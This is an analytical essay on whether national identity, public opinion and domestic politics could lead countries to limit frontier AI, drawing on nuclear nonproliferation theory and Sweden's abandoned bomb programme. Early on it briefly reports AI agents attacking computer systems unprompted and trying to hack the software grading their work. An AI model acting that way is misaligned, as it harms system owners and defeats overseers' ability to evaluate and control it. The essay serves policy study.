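# National identity, public opinion and civil society as sources of restraint in frontier AI

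## What would it mean for a country to limit its own frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A voluntary national limit is a restriction that a country places on its own development, hosting or use of those models without another state forcing it to. Such a limit could be as mild as a signed statement of principle or as severe as a law against building systems above a certain capability. Interest in the idea grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies themselves began to ask for slower development.

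A handful of US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most frontier models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Building a model means training a neural network on huge amounts of data with many thousands of specialised chips, which requires large data centres and a great deal of money. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States might reassure rival powers, observes that companies seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build these models in the United States. A national limit would therefore apply mostly to private firms, and a government would have to impose it by law or by withholding permits because it has no programme of its own to cancel.

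### Why some people want a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a future swarm, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do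 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He now believes an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk.

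Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, shares part of the concern. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that it sees evidence that AI companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, and that how far this will go is highly uncertain (transcript of Burnham reading from the letter, in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

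According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. In theory, any of them could have slowed down that day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and President Donald Trump. Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people across the board, "wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first and because the benefits, above all in medicine, are so large. A country that held back might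 lose some of those benefits and let authoritarian states get there first.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a powerful technology that spread less than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He had just received a secret study listing eight more countries that might have weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight never built any. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that nine countries have the bomb today and about two dozen keep some of the means to make one. He argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. He credits alliances, export controls, the threat of sanctions and,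 perhaps most of all, a shared standard of how states should behave. Others point to domestic influences: how a country saw itself, what its public wanted and who campaigned. If these influences helped keep some capable states from building a weapon, they might also lead a country to limit its AI.

### From declarations to bans

A government can easily claim credit for restraint, so the claim should be checked against what the country gave up. That might be a more capable model, a data centre, a year of progress or the use of a product, but it has to be something the country could actually have had. The size of the loss also matters. Amodei proposes a coordinated slowdown, which he argues would allow time for safety work while developers kept their commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead. If he is right, Americans would wait somewhat longer for new drugs and other benefits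 but would lose no ground to anyone. A country that slowed down alone would face the same delay and also lose ground to its competitors.

A country gives up the least by signing a declaration. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) together with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. No signatory promises not to build a model. Three weeks later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must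 always retain control over AI systems. A principle like that could one day rule something out, but so far one cannot point to a model, data centre or product that Britain has gone without because of it.

Safety conditions on products cost more, because a company that fails to meet them loses sales. The European Union's AI Act is a law of this type, and it places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a stricter US bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would require federal approval before anyone could deploy advanced AI systems. Under such a rule, a country that imports most of its AI gives up early access to some models, and foreign developers bear the rest of the cost. The United States would be delaying its own firms' sales. In either case, a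 rule that covers only sales doesn't stop a company from training a model and using it in-house, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place.

A government can also refuse to host the data centres used to train AI models. Officials can enforce this fairly easily because the server clusters that train large models are hard to hide, as Robichaud points out in Asterisk. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to impose a statewide freeze on new data centres, which lasts one year and covers sites drawing 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Stafford (2026) reported on 1 December that the Australian state of Queensland had put a 60-day hold on plans for what would be the country's biggest data centre (*State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash*).

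New York and Queensland both put off real investment, so they pass the test in a small way. Neither is a country, though, and a developer can often build across the state line. They also weren't acting out of fear of AI. New York wanted time to write rules protecting the environment and the power grid, according to Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres* (2026), and Queensland wanted to look harder at the project's impact. A bill introduced in the US Congress on 25 March 2026 proposed a national freeze, partly because of AI's dangers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) describes a moratorium lasting until safeguards against the technology's threats are in place, and Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports the sponsors' argument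 that it would give time to write them. Data centres also run the AI services that people already use, so a freeze would constrain those as well as the training of new models.

A cap on training limits development itself. It might set a ceiling on the computing power used to train any one model, or a minimum wait between models. The nearest example comes from a company, Anthropic, which has said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days.

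In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the critic Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly few. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, waits of 14 days each would add up to twelve weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half, close to the extra time that Amodei says would make a large difference. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not see it as much of a sacrifice either.

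The strongest limit is a decision not to build AI above a stated capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would forbid developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call, it would also ban less extreme systems that show what the sponsors regard as precursors of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal department had written its rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

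Here the United States would be giving up a great deal that its companies are trying hard to build. How much would depend on where the limit is set. Amodei already describes AI as surpassing people in domain after domain, so regulators would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is, possibly for models that are close to release. Cappelletti reports that the bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has said that some people inside and outside the tech industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

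### What does not count as a limit

A country's inability to train frontier models can easily be mistaken for restraint. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration alongside France and Japan, but it has no frontier developer, so its intentions can't be inferred from the fact that it trains no frontier models. Most countries are in much the same position, but they can still choose whether to host data centres and how to use frontier models. A government that turned away a large data centre, or kept frontier models out of its army, would be giving up something it could have had, even if it could never train such a model.

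Restraint that another state obtains through rewards or pressure does not count either. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance, and the superpowers made protection for their allies conditional on forgoing the bomb, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. These rewards and pressures explain much of why the countries went without nuclear weapons, with little need to invoke national identity or public opinion. The closest parallel in AI is the US export controls that keep advanced chips from China. If a Chinese company trains a smaller model because it cannot get the chips, the US government set that limit. A mutual slowdown between the United States and China would be a mixed case, since each would choose to hold back, but in exchange for the other's restraint. Patell and Guest use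 "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a credible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, which the United States could keep while building AI as fast as it liked.

Finally, a government may call on others to stop or slow down. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Many of them lead middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Australia, which have diplomatic or economic weight but cannot match the United States or China alone. Neither the United States nor China signed. The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, governments to coordinate their standards, and UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. It does not oblige any signatory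 to build, host or use less AI than before, though signing may have lost them some goodwill in Washington, where Trump dismisses such efforts as a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

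## How can identity, norms or domestic politics make a government hold back?

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three models of why states build or forgo the bomb. In the security model, which is the usual explanation, a country goes without nuclear weapons because it feels safe enough without them. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as nuclear scientists who want funding or a prime minister who wants votes. In the norms model, a government builds or forgoes the bomb because the choice symbolizes what kind of country it runs, judged by norms, or shared standards of proper conduct for states. Other political scientists have traced restraint to how a leader sees the nation, how governments respond to a norm, and which groups keep a government in power.

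### What threats leave unexplained

In the security model, states must protect themselves because no world government will. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds its own and a weak one relies on a nuclear ally for protection. Restraint follows when the threat is small or fades. Proponents often cite South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion and Cuban troops in Angola. By 1989, Angola had a ceasefire, Namibia's independence had been agreed and the Cold War had ended.

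India fits less well. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. India could have had its own by the mid-to-late 1960s, but Sagan finds no crash programme and no consistent effort to get a nuclear ally's protection. Instead, officials argued over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was opposed, partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out reactors and separation plants. Bhabha's successor then stopped the preparations.

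When Indira Gandhi finally approved a nuclear test in 1974, the defence minister learned of the decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government's popularity had recently fallen to a record low, and public support for her rose by a third within a month of the test. Sagan grants that this does not prove her motive. But her government tested the bomb without asking the armed forces how they would use one, so it was probably not thinking mainly about China.

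Insecurity is also too common to explain why only a few states have built nuclear weapons. In *Author's Response*, her reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen lists Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan among the many states that faced conflict or stronger neighbours, had no outside security guarantee and never resorted to nuclear weapons. A threat may be part of the reason a state builds the bomb, but other factors must determine which threatened states do.

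### Leaders who never want the bomb

Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), asks instead why any state has the bomb at all. He explains it by the leader's national identity conception, which he defines in the chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* as the leader's own sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks compared with others. Citizens share the same symbols and memories but interpret them differently, so two prime ministers of one country can hold different conceptions.

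Hymans classifies leaders by how they see their nation on two dimensions. The first is solidarity, or what the nation stands for. An "oppositional" leader believes the nation's interests and values naturally clash with its rival's. A "sportsmanlike" leader thinks both sides belong to a wider community, though they may compete hard, like two teams in a league. The second is status, or how high the nation stands. A "nationalist", in Hymans's special sense, believes the nation is naturally the rival's equal or better, while a "subaltern" believes it naturally ranks below. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of leader, and Hymans derives a set of nuclear policies for each.

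| Type of leader | Seek the bomb? | Build independent nuclear technology? | Resist non-proliferation rules? | Seek a superpower's protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear, leaning yes |
| Oppositional subaltern | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
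| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear, leaning no |

Emotions connect these beliefs to the decision to build a bomb. Opposition produces fear, which makes the threat look larger, narrows the leader's thinking and creates an urge to act soon. The leader also wants to feel less afraid, and a bomb can help with that whether or not it makes the country safer. Nationalism produces pride. A proud leader believes the country can build a credible deterrent, underestimates the chance of accidents and prefers to act alone even when an ally offers help. A leader who feels both fear and pride is likely to decide quickly and with little calculation, because building the bomb has become a way to express national identity.

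Neither fear nor pride alone leads a leader to seek nuclear weapons. A frightened leader without pride doubts that the country could manage its own deterrent and looks for an ally's protection. A proud leader without fear sees no reason to provoke the neighbours, and may even think that going without the bomb brings more prestige. Hymans (2021) illustrates this with France up to the mid-1950s in *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, an account of how he came to write the book. Supporters and opponents of a French bomb feared Germany about equally, but disagreed over whether France could stand up to Germany alone.

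If Hymans is right, restraint is the normal case. Nobody can work out in advance how a bomb will affect a country's security, alliances, economy and politics. In 1965 the political scientist Stephen Cohen listed 34 arguments about the bomb circulating among Indian elites, many of them contradictory. Faced with that uncertainty, most leaders don't try to build one, even without a mass movement to stop them. Switzerland, for example, went without the bomb even though its voters had refused to ban it.

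This was hard to see at the time. Asterisk quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. But by the mid-1970s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began to influence governments' decisions, there were already many more states that could build the bomb than states that had. Hymans concludes that the treaty has looked so successful largely because few leaders wanted the bomb. He also uses this gap to argue against Sagan. Most capable states have nuclear weapons somewhere in their region, would like more prestige and have scientists who would welcome the work. If any one of those motives were enough, far more of these states would have built the bomb.

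This kind of restraint is common but depends heavily on who leads the government. Every Australian prime minister from Robert Menzies to William McMahon feared Asian communism, but only John Gorton pushed hard for a bomb, and Australia never decided to build one. Hymans's theory can accommodate this because it also requires the leader to have a fair degree of control over the state, and the country to have some nuclear experience and active dealings with the rival. Colleagues, officials and campaigners therefore matter most in the rare case when a leader wants the weapon.

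If a government does nothing, its country will have no nuclear weapons, but its companies may well build frontier AI models. Inaction therefore favours restraint only where AI development depends on the state, for example for funding.

### Three reasons to follow a norm

Hymans explains why many leaders never wanted the bomb, but not why some governments that did want it, or at least worked towards it, then stopped. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), studies Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany using three ideas from social psychology. Under persuasion, a government's preferences change and it no longer wants the weapon. Under social conformity, it still wants the weapon but holds back to win approval or avoid disapproval. Under identification, it follows the example of another state that matters to it, out of desire or habit.

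All three lead a government to sign the same treaty, so only the private record can tell them apart. If people in government were persuaded, their papers should show the same people arguing for the bomb early on and against it later, for reasons that would hold even if nobody else were watching. Sweden may be an example. *Sweden and the Atomic Bomb* (Jonter, 2020) cites the diary of Foreign Minister Östen Undén, who recorded in December 1957 that Prime Minister Tage Erlander had once favoured tactical nuclear weapons and was now almost against them. But Erlander led a divided party, which gave him other reasons to shift, so the diary is better evidence that he changed his mind than of why he did.

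A government that is conforming should look more calculating than one that has been persuaded. Ministers would talk about embarrassment at the United Nations or the goodwill they could gain by signing, while engineers quietly kept the option open. Under identification, officials would be expected to ask what an admired country was doing and spend little time on the merits. The difference matters because a persuaded government should keep to the norm even if others break it, whereas a conforming one may reconsider as soon as the disapproval weakens.

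The main objection is that states often gave way to pressure that had little to do with norms. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studies West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and argues that security guarantees may not be enough to stop an ally from building the bomb. The protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. A defender of Rublee could call West Germany's response conformity, since the Germans wanted to avoid a penalty. But her definition covers social penalties, and losing an army's protection is a military penalty. If conformity included every kind of pressure, no case could count against it. A better reply is that motives can be mixed, and that historians should look at which penalties ministers discussed. If German ministers worried almost entirely about American troops, security explains the German case better than conformity does.

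### Who gains from a programme and who pays

Sagan's domestic politics model has a different weakness. Sagan admits that nobody had a developed theory of when the scientists, officers and politicians who want a bomb become strong enough to get it. Without such a theory, the model can explain any outcome after the fact by saying that the winning side was stronger. Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) had already supplied part of that theory by examining how a government's supporters earn their living.

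Some coalitions stay in power by promising growth through trade and foreign investment. Their supporters include exporters, large banks, skilled workers in internationally connected firms, and the state's monetary agencies. From the 1970s, these groups risked losing access to foreign markets, capital and technology if their country left its nuclear intentions unclear. They also had a domestic reason to dislike a nuclear programme, which sustained the large state agencies and industries they wanted to shrink. In Argentina and Brazil, multibillion-dollar nuclear investments were cut early when the state scaled back its activities in the 1980s and 1990s.

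Other coalitions rely on self-sufficiency, state industry and nationalism. They draw support from state employees, firms that compete with imports, unskilled workers, and politicians who hand out jobs in state enterprises. Foreign sanctions hurt these groups less, and their leaders can promote a bomb as a nationalist cause. Solingen uses the contrast to explain why governments in East Asia mostly turned away from nuclear weapons while several in the Middle East pursued them.

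Whether a country is a democracy makes less difference to restraint than one might expect. Solingen notes that elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up nuclear weapons, while military dictatorships in Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980. This suggests that having a vote is not enough for the public to produce restraint. Exporters can have more influence than the general public because they know what a programme would cost them.

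Critics reply that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan held back from building nuclear weapons because the United States protected and pressed them. Solingen answers that protection did not stop North Korea, Pakistan, France or Britain, and that Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa reversed course without it. She also argues that governments chose the American alliance, and gave in to American demands, because both suited a strategy of growth through trade. Her first point is strong, but the second is harder to test in Taiwan, which relied on the United States for defence and on exports and foreign investment for growth, so the two explanations predict much the same behaviour. On Japan, Solingen concedes that too many causes favoured restraint to call any one of them decisive.

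Solingen's theory depends on outsiders making the programme expensive, a condition that matters a good deal outside the nuclear field. She says that a firm importing advanced computers might not care about its government's nuclear policy if that policy had no effect on its imports. She also limits the argument to "fence-sitters", her term for undecided states below the great powers. The original five nuclear powers made their choices in a less integrated world economy, and she accepts that competition over security explains nearly all of what they did.

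### Inferring identity from the behaviour it is meant to explain

Many explanations based on national identity are circular because the only evidence for the identity is the behavior it is supposed to explain. For example, someone might argue that a country did not build the bomb because it is peaceful, and then cite the absence of a bomb as evidence that it is peaceful. The claim that Europe regulates AI because it sees itself as a regulator has the same problem if the regulation is the only evidence for that self-image.

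The security explanation can be just as circular. Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to a threat they assume caused it, or start from restraint and look for a threat that they assume faded. Solingen likewise criticizes the claim that a state went nuclear because of acute insecurity when the only evidence of acute insecurity is the nuclear test. Measuring the cause separately from the result avoids this problem. That is easiest for Solingen's own theory, because a government's trade policy and main backers are usually public knowledge. It is hardest for persuasion, where treating a signature on the treaty as proof of changed preferences is also circular.

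Hymans tried to solve the problem by counting how leaders' speeches compared the nation with others, then using the counts to place each leader on the two dimensions. He had learned to distrust his own impressions as a student in Paris, when he told a French friend that French history textbooks were anti-American, then tallied their positive and negative statements and found that he was wrong. His first coding rules were so elaborate that he later replaced them and remeasured nearly everything. Most of the new measurements differed only slightly from the old ones, which is reassuring.

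In the first version of Hymans's theory, fear and hatred of an enemy were enough to make a leader seek the bomb. Australia contradicted this, because a series of frightened prime ministers mostly did not want one. Hymans then added the second dimension, sorted the prime ministers again, and found that only Gorton fell into the category of leaders likely to seek the bomb. Revising a theory to fit the evidence is good practice, but Australia cannot then count as independent support for the revised version. India and Argentina, which he researched afterwards, are better tests. *Divining Nuclear Intentions* (Potter and Mukhatzhanova, 2008) reviews Hymans's book and Solingen's, and finds both compelling but inclined to overinterpret their evidence.

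A stricter test would take speeches from before the decision, remove anything about nuclear weapons, and give the rest to coders who did not know which leaders had wanted the bomb. It would also leave out a country's disarmament campaigns abroad, since a government can campaign for reasons other than national identity. Burford (2016) studies such campaigns by Canada and New Zealand in *National Identity and Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy*, and reports that almost nobody had examined whether national identity drives them.

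### A rich democracy considers a frontier training run

A hypothetical democracy of 20 million people depends on exports, buys most of its AI from American companies and has a defence treaty with the United States. Its cabinet has to decide whether to spend several billion dollars training a model to match the best American ones. The country has the engineers and can get the chips, so a refusal would count as restraint. It would still be a weak limit, because private companies could go ahead without the government's money.

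The security model predicts that the cabinet will decline to fund the run as long as it trusts the United States to keep supplying good AI models and to defend the country. If Washington threatened to cut off access, or a hostile neighbour gained a military advantage from AI, the cabinet would be expected to fund the run or find another protector. The security model would be hard to defend if access became plainly unreliable and the cabinet neither funded the run nor looked for help.

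On the domestic politics model, the outcome depends on who wants the run funded. A national laboratory, an energy company with power to sell and a minister facing an election could form a coalition, and the laboratory might produce a cost estimate as optimistic as Bhabha's. If the coalition controls what the cabinet hears, the run will probably go ahead. A decision to fund the run would count against the model if the laboratory was lukewarm, no industry had asked for it and no minister stood to gain.

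Hymans would look at the prime minister. He would expect one who sees a particular foreign power as a natural enemy, and the country as that power's equal, to approve the training run quickly and dismiss the cost. He would expect one who fears the same power but doubts the country can keep up to ask the United States for more access and protection. The prediction for a proud prime minister with no enemy depends on whether a frontier model is more like a bomb or a nuclear power industry. Such a leader would turn down a bomb but want the industry for growth and prestige, and might resent foreign rules about it. The second comparison seems closer because frontier models are commercial products from the start, so Hymans's theory gives much less reason to expect restraint with AI than with the bomb. He also expects ordinary politics and cost-benefit analysis to settle smaller decisions, and a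 cabinet that can cancel the next run may treat this one as a smaller decision.

A researcher could test the theory by coding a leader's earlier speeches, on subjects other than AI, for fear and pride. It would count against the theory if a leader who showed neither hastily decided to build, or if a leader who showed both and had full control of the government refused to.

Norms can do little here until governments agree on what is improper. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries called for testing before deployment, which a country could honour while still training a frontier model. Prestige might even encourage governments to build one, if having a national model came to be seen as a sign of a modern state. If a norm against new frontier training runs did take hold, then on Rublee's account a cabinet persuaded by it would refuse even if it could build in secret. A cabinet that was only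 conforming would keep its engineers and chips ready, and one that identified with, say, Canada would change its mind when Canada did. If cabinet papers showed that ministers had refused on cost alone, before any such norm existed, the norm would not explain their refusal.

The most surprising result comes from Solingen's theory, in which export-led governments gave up the bomb because it endangered trade and investment. A training run currently endangers neither and may attract both, so such a government would have no commercial reason to limit private developers, though it might dislike a costly state project that competed with them. A coalition built on self-sufficiency would be keener to pay for a national model. The prediction changes if major trading partners refuse chips or market access to countries that build without agreed limits, because exporters would then want the government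 to comply. The theory would fail if an export-led government paid for a training run despite losing trade, or if an inward-looking government with the money and engineers turned one down.

Researchers could check some predictions of Hymans's and Solingen's theories within months, because speeches, trade policy and campaign donations are public in most democracies. But cabinet papers often stay closed for decades, so outsiders may not know for a long time whether a government that held back had been persuaded or was only pretending to be.

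## Did public debate stop the Swedish bomb?

In the 1950s Sweden was a neutral democracy with its own uranium, good physicists and a plan for 100 tactical nuclear weapons, small bombs meant mainly for use against an invading army. In August 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to have none. Swedes spent much of the time in between arguing about the bomb, in parliament, in churches and in nearly 3,000 newspaper and magazine articles from 1954 to 1959 alone. The debate helped stop the bomb, but mostly indirectly. It split the governing party, and the prime minister kept it together by putting off the decision. During the delay the armed forces lost interest, the United States made a Swedish bomb harder to build, and most of the public came to oppose it.

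### Secret work, 1945 to 1954

Thomas Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) reconstructs the early years from the declassified files of FOA, the Swedish defence research institute. FOA was four months old when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Eleven days later, on 17 August 1945, the representative of the Supreme Commander, Sweden's top military officer, asked FOA for an account of the new weapon. The same day, the Supreme Commander applied to the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons, and parliament approved the funding.

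FOA's scientists estimated in 1948 that Swedish bombs would cost 50 million kronor a year. In 1949 FOA made an agreement with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company founded two years earlier to develop civilian nuclear power. FOA would research the weapon, and the company would build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium, the planned explosive. The same reactors could supply both electricity and plutonium for bombs. FOA and the company chose reactors that use heavy water, a rare form of water that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Sweden had plenty of uranium, and strict US export controls made it hard to import any for a weapons programme.

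Few people outside a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists knew about this. The head of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, said publicly in 1952 that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons, but serious debate began only in 1954, when Supreme Commander Nils Swedlund argued for them in a published defence report, ÖB-54.

By November 1955 FOA had a fairly clear design for a weapon weighing about 100 kilograms and containing 6 kilograms of plutonium. Making three a year would cost 250 million kronor to set up and 30 million a year to run, and production was eight to ten years away. Jonter concludes that Sweden already had a "latent capability" that year, meaning it could have started a programme to make at least one bomb a year. Earlier scholars, working from open sources, had put the date at 1957.

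### A split in the governing party

Swedlund's report pushed the parties to take sides. According to Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), in 1955 the Conservatives wanted the bomb, the Liberals leaned towards it, and the Centre Party had no position. The Social Democrats, who had governed under Tage Erlander since 1946, had leading members on both sides and a pacifist wing that opposed any expansion of the armed forces.

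The Federation of Social Democratic Women belonged to the party's pacifist wing and became the strongest voice against the bomb. Its chair, Inga Thorsson, sat on the party board, so she could fight the plan inside the leadership as well as in public. Her ally Östen Undén, the foreign minister and one of the most influential members of the cabinet, circulated a memorandum against the bomb to his fellow ministers.

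Erlander still favoured the bomb. He had studied some physics at university, and an old college friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson, advised him on nuclear matters. Erlander wanted his party to agree in private before he negotiated with the Liberals and Conservatives. But the Conservatives were pressing the issue, and in February 1956 he proposed to the party board that they postpone the decision until 1958. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

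His first argument had some basis. Between May 1953 and April 1954, FOA's estimate of the uranium needed to start making three to five bombs a year had risen from 10–40 tons to 100–160 tons. But the proposal was also good party management, because it gave opponents time to campaign and supporters time to prepare. Thorsson told the board that her federation would oppose the bomb publicly. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, then walked out in protest, and the rest of the board agreed to wait.

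The opponents did not have majority public support at this point. In 1957, the year after the meeting, a poll found 40% of Swedes in favour of the bomb, 36% against and 24% unsure. Erlander postponed because an organised minority within his own party was ready to fight him openly. He could have ignored Thorsson's federation more easily if it had been an independent pressure group of the same size.

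In 1958 FOA prepared a "device programme" in case parliament voted for the bomb and a "protection programme", on defence against nuclear attack, in case it voted against. Erlander's government asked for only the protection programme and said it was too early for a final decision. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed. The Conservatives still wanted tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a decision, and parliament passed the bill in July.

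Politicians called this policy "freedom of action". It was a form of hedging, which means keeping the ability to build something while putting off the decision to build it. The policy did not end the quarrel among the Social Democrats, so late in 1958 Erlander set up and chaired a party committee with members from both sides. Its secretary was Olof Palme, who succeeded Erlander as prime minister in 1969. In *Sweden and the Atomic Bomb*, Jonter credits Palme with finding the compromise. Sweden would do more research on protection and leave the decision to the 1960s, when international events might show whether it could be safe without the bomb. The committee also ruled out research aimed directly at making a bomb.

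The opponents accepted Palme's terms, and the committee published its conclusions in December 1959. Within days the Liberals and the Centre Party had adopted the same position. Jonter regards this as the turning point, because it left the Conservatives as the only party supporting the Supreme Commander.

### Campaigners and public opinion

Outside parliament, unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups publicly opposed the bomb. In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of AMSA, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. AMSA sent academics and cultural figures to speak and debate around the country. It recruited from a fairly broad political range but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that opponents and the press could not dismiss it as a communist front. Thorsson organised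 grassroots meetings and in 1959 published the book *No! to Swedish Atomic Weapons*.

A second organisation, the Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, began in 1961. Gustafsson and Ericsson (2025), in *The Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, 1961–1967*, describe a group that opposed both the Swedish plans and the wider arms race. It staged remembrances of past nuclear explosions, called for international negotiations and refused to side with either East or West. Some members later wanted to fight imperialism as well, which caused conflict over the campaign's purpose. It broke up in 1967 after achieving only one of its aims, the end of the Swedish plans.

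Both groups formed too late to claim full credit. AMSA did not exist when Erlander first postponed the decision in 1956, though it may have added to the pressure on him in 1958 and 1959. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament started more than a year after Palme's compromise, so it can't have caused the delay. In the year the Campaign began, Erlander told Undén that he now thought the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. The Campaign may have made it harder for a later government to revive the plans.

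Swedish opinion turned against the bomb in these years. In 1965, 17% of Swedes wanted the bomb, 69% were against it and 14% were unsure. A 1967 poll found 19% in favour and 73% against. Jonter reports the answers but not the wording of the questions, so the small differences between 1965 and 1967 may mean nothing. The change since 1957 is far too large to dismiss on those grounds. By 1965, support had fallen by 23 percentage points and opposition had risen by 33, which suggests that the campaign against the bomb won over undecided people as well as former supporters.

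Politicians, as well as campaigners, were persuading the public. Undén was promoting disarmament at the United Nations, where Sweden took a seat on the Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests the same month. After 1959 the leaders of the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Centre Party no longer called for a bomb. *Atomic Bombast* (Cole 1996), as summarised by the Stimson Center, argues that official talk of disarmament and neutrality helped to create the public's opposition, which then made leaders afraid to build. If so, public opinion was partly a result of the postponement and helped to make it permanent.

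### Bomb research under the name of protection

Parliament had approved only research on protection against the bomb, but the government told it that nobody could clearly separate this from research on building one. This was partly true, because scientists who want to protect a city from a bomb have to know what the bomb does, and that depends partly on how it is built. In fiscal year 1958/59, FOA finished a plutonium laboratory and tested a furnace for casting plutonium metal. The 1960 defence bill then widened the definition of protection research and left the government to set its limits.

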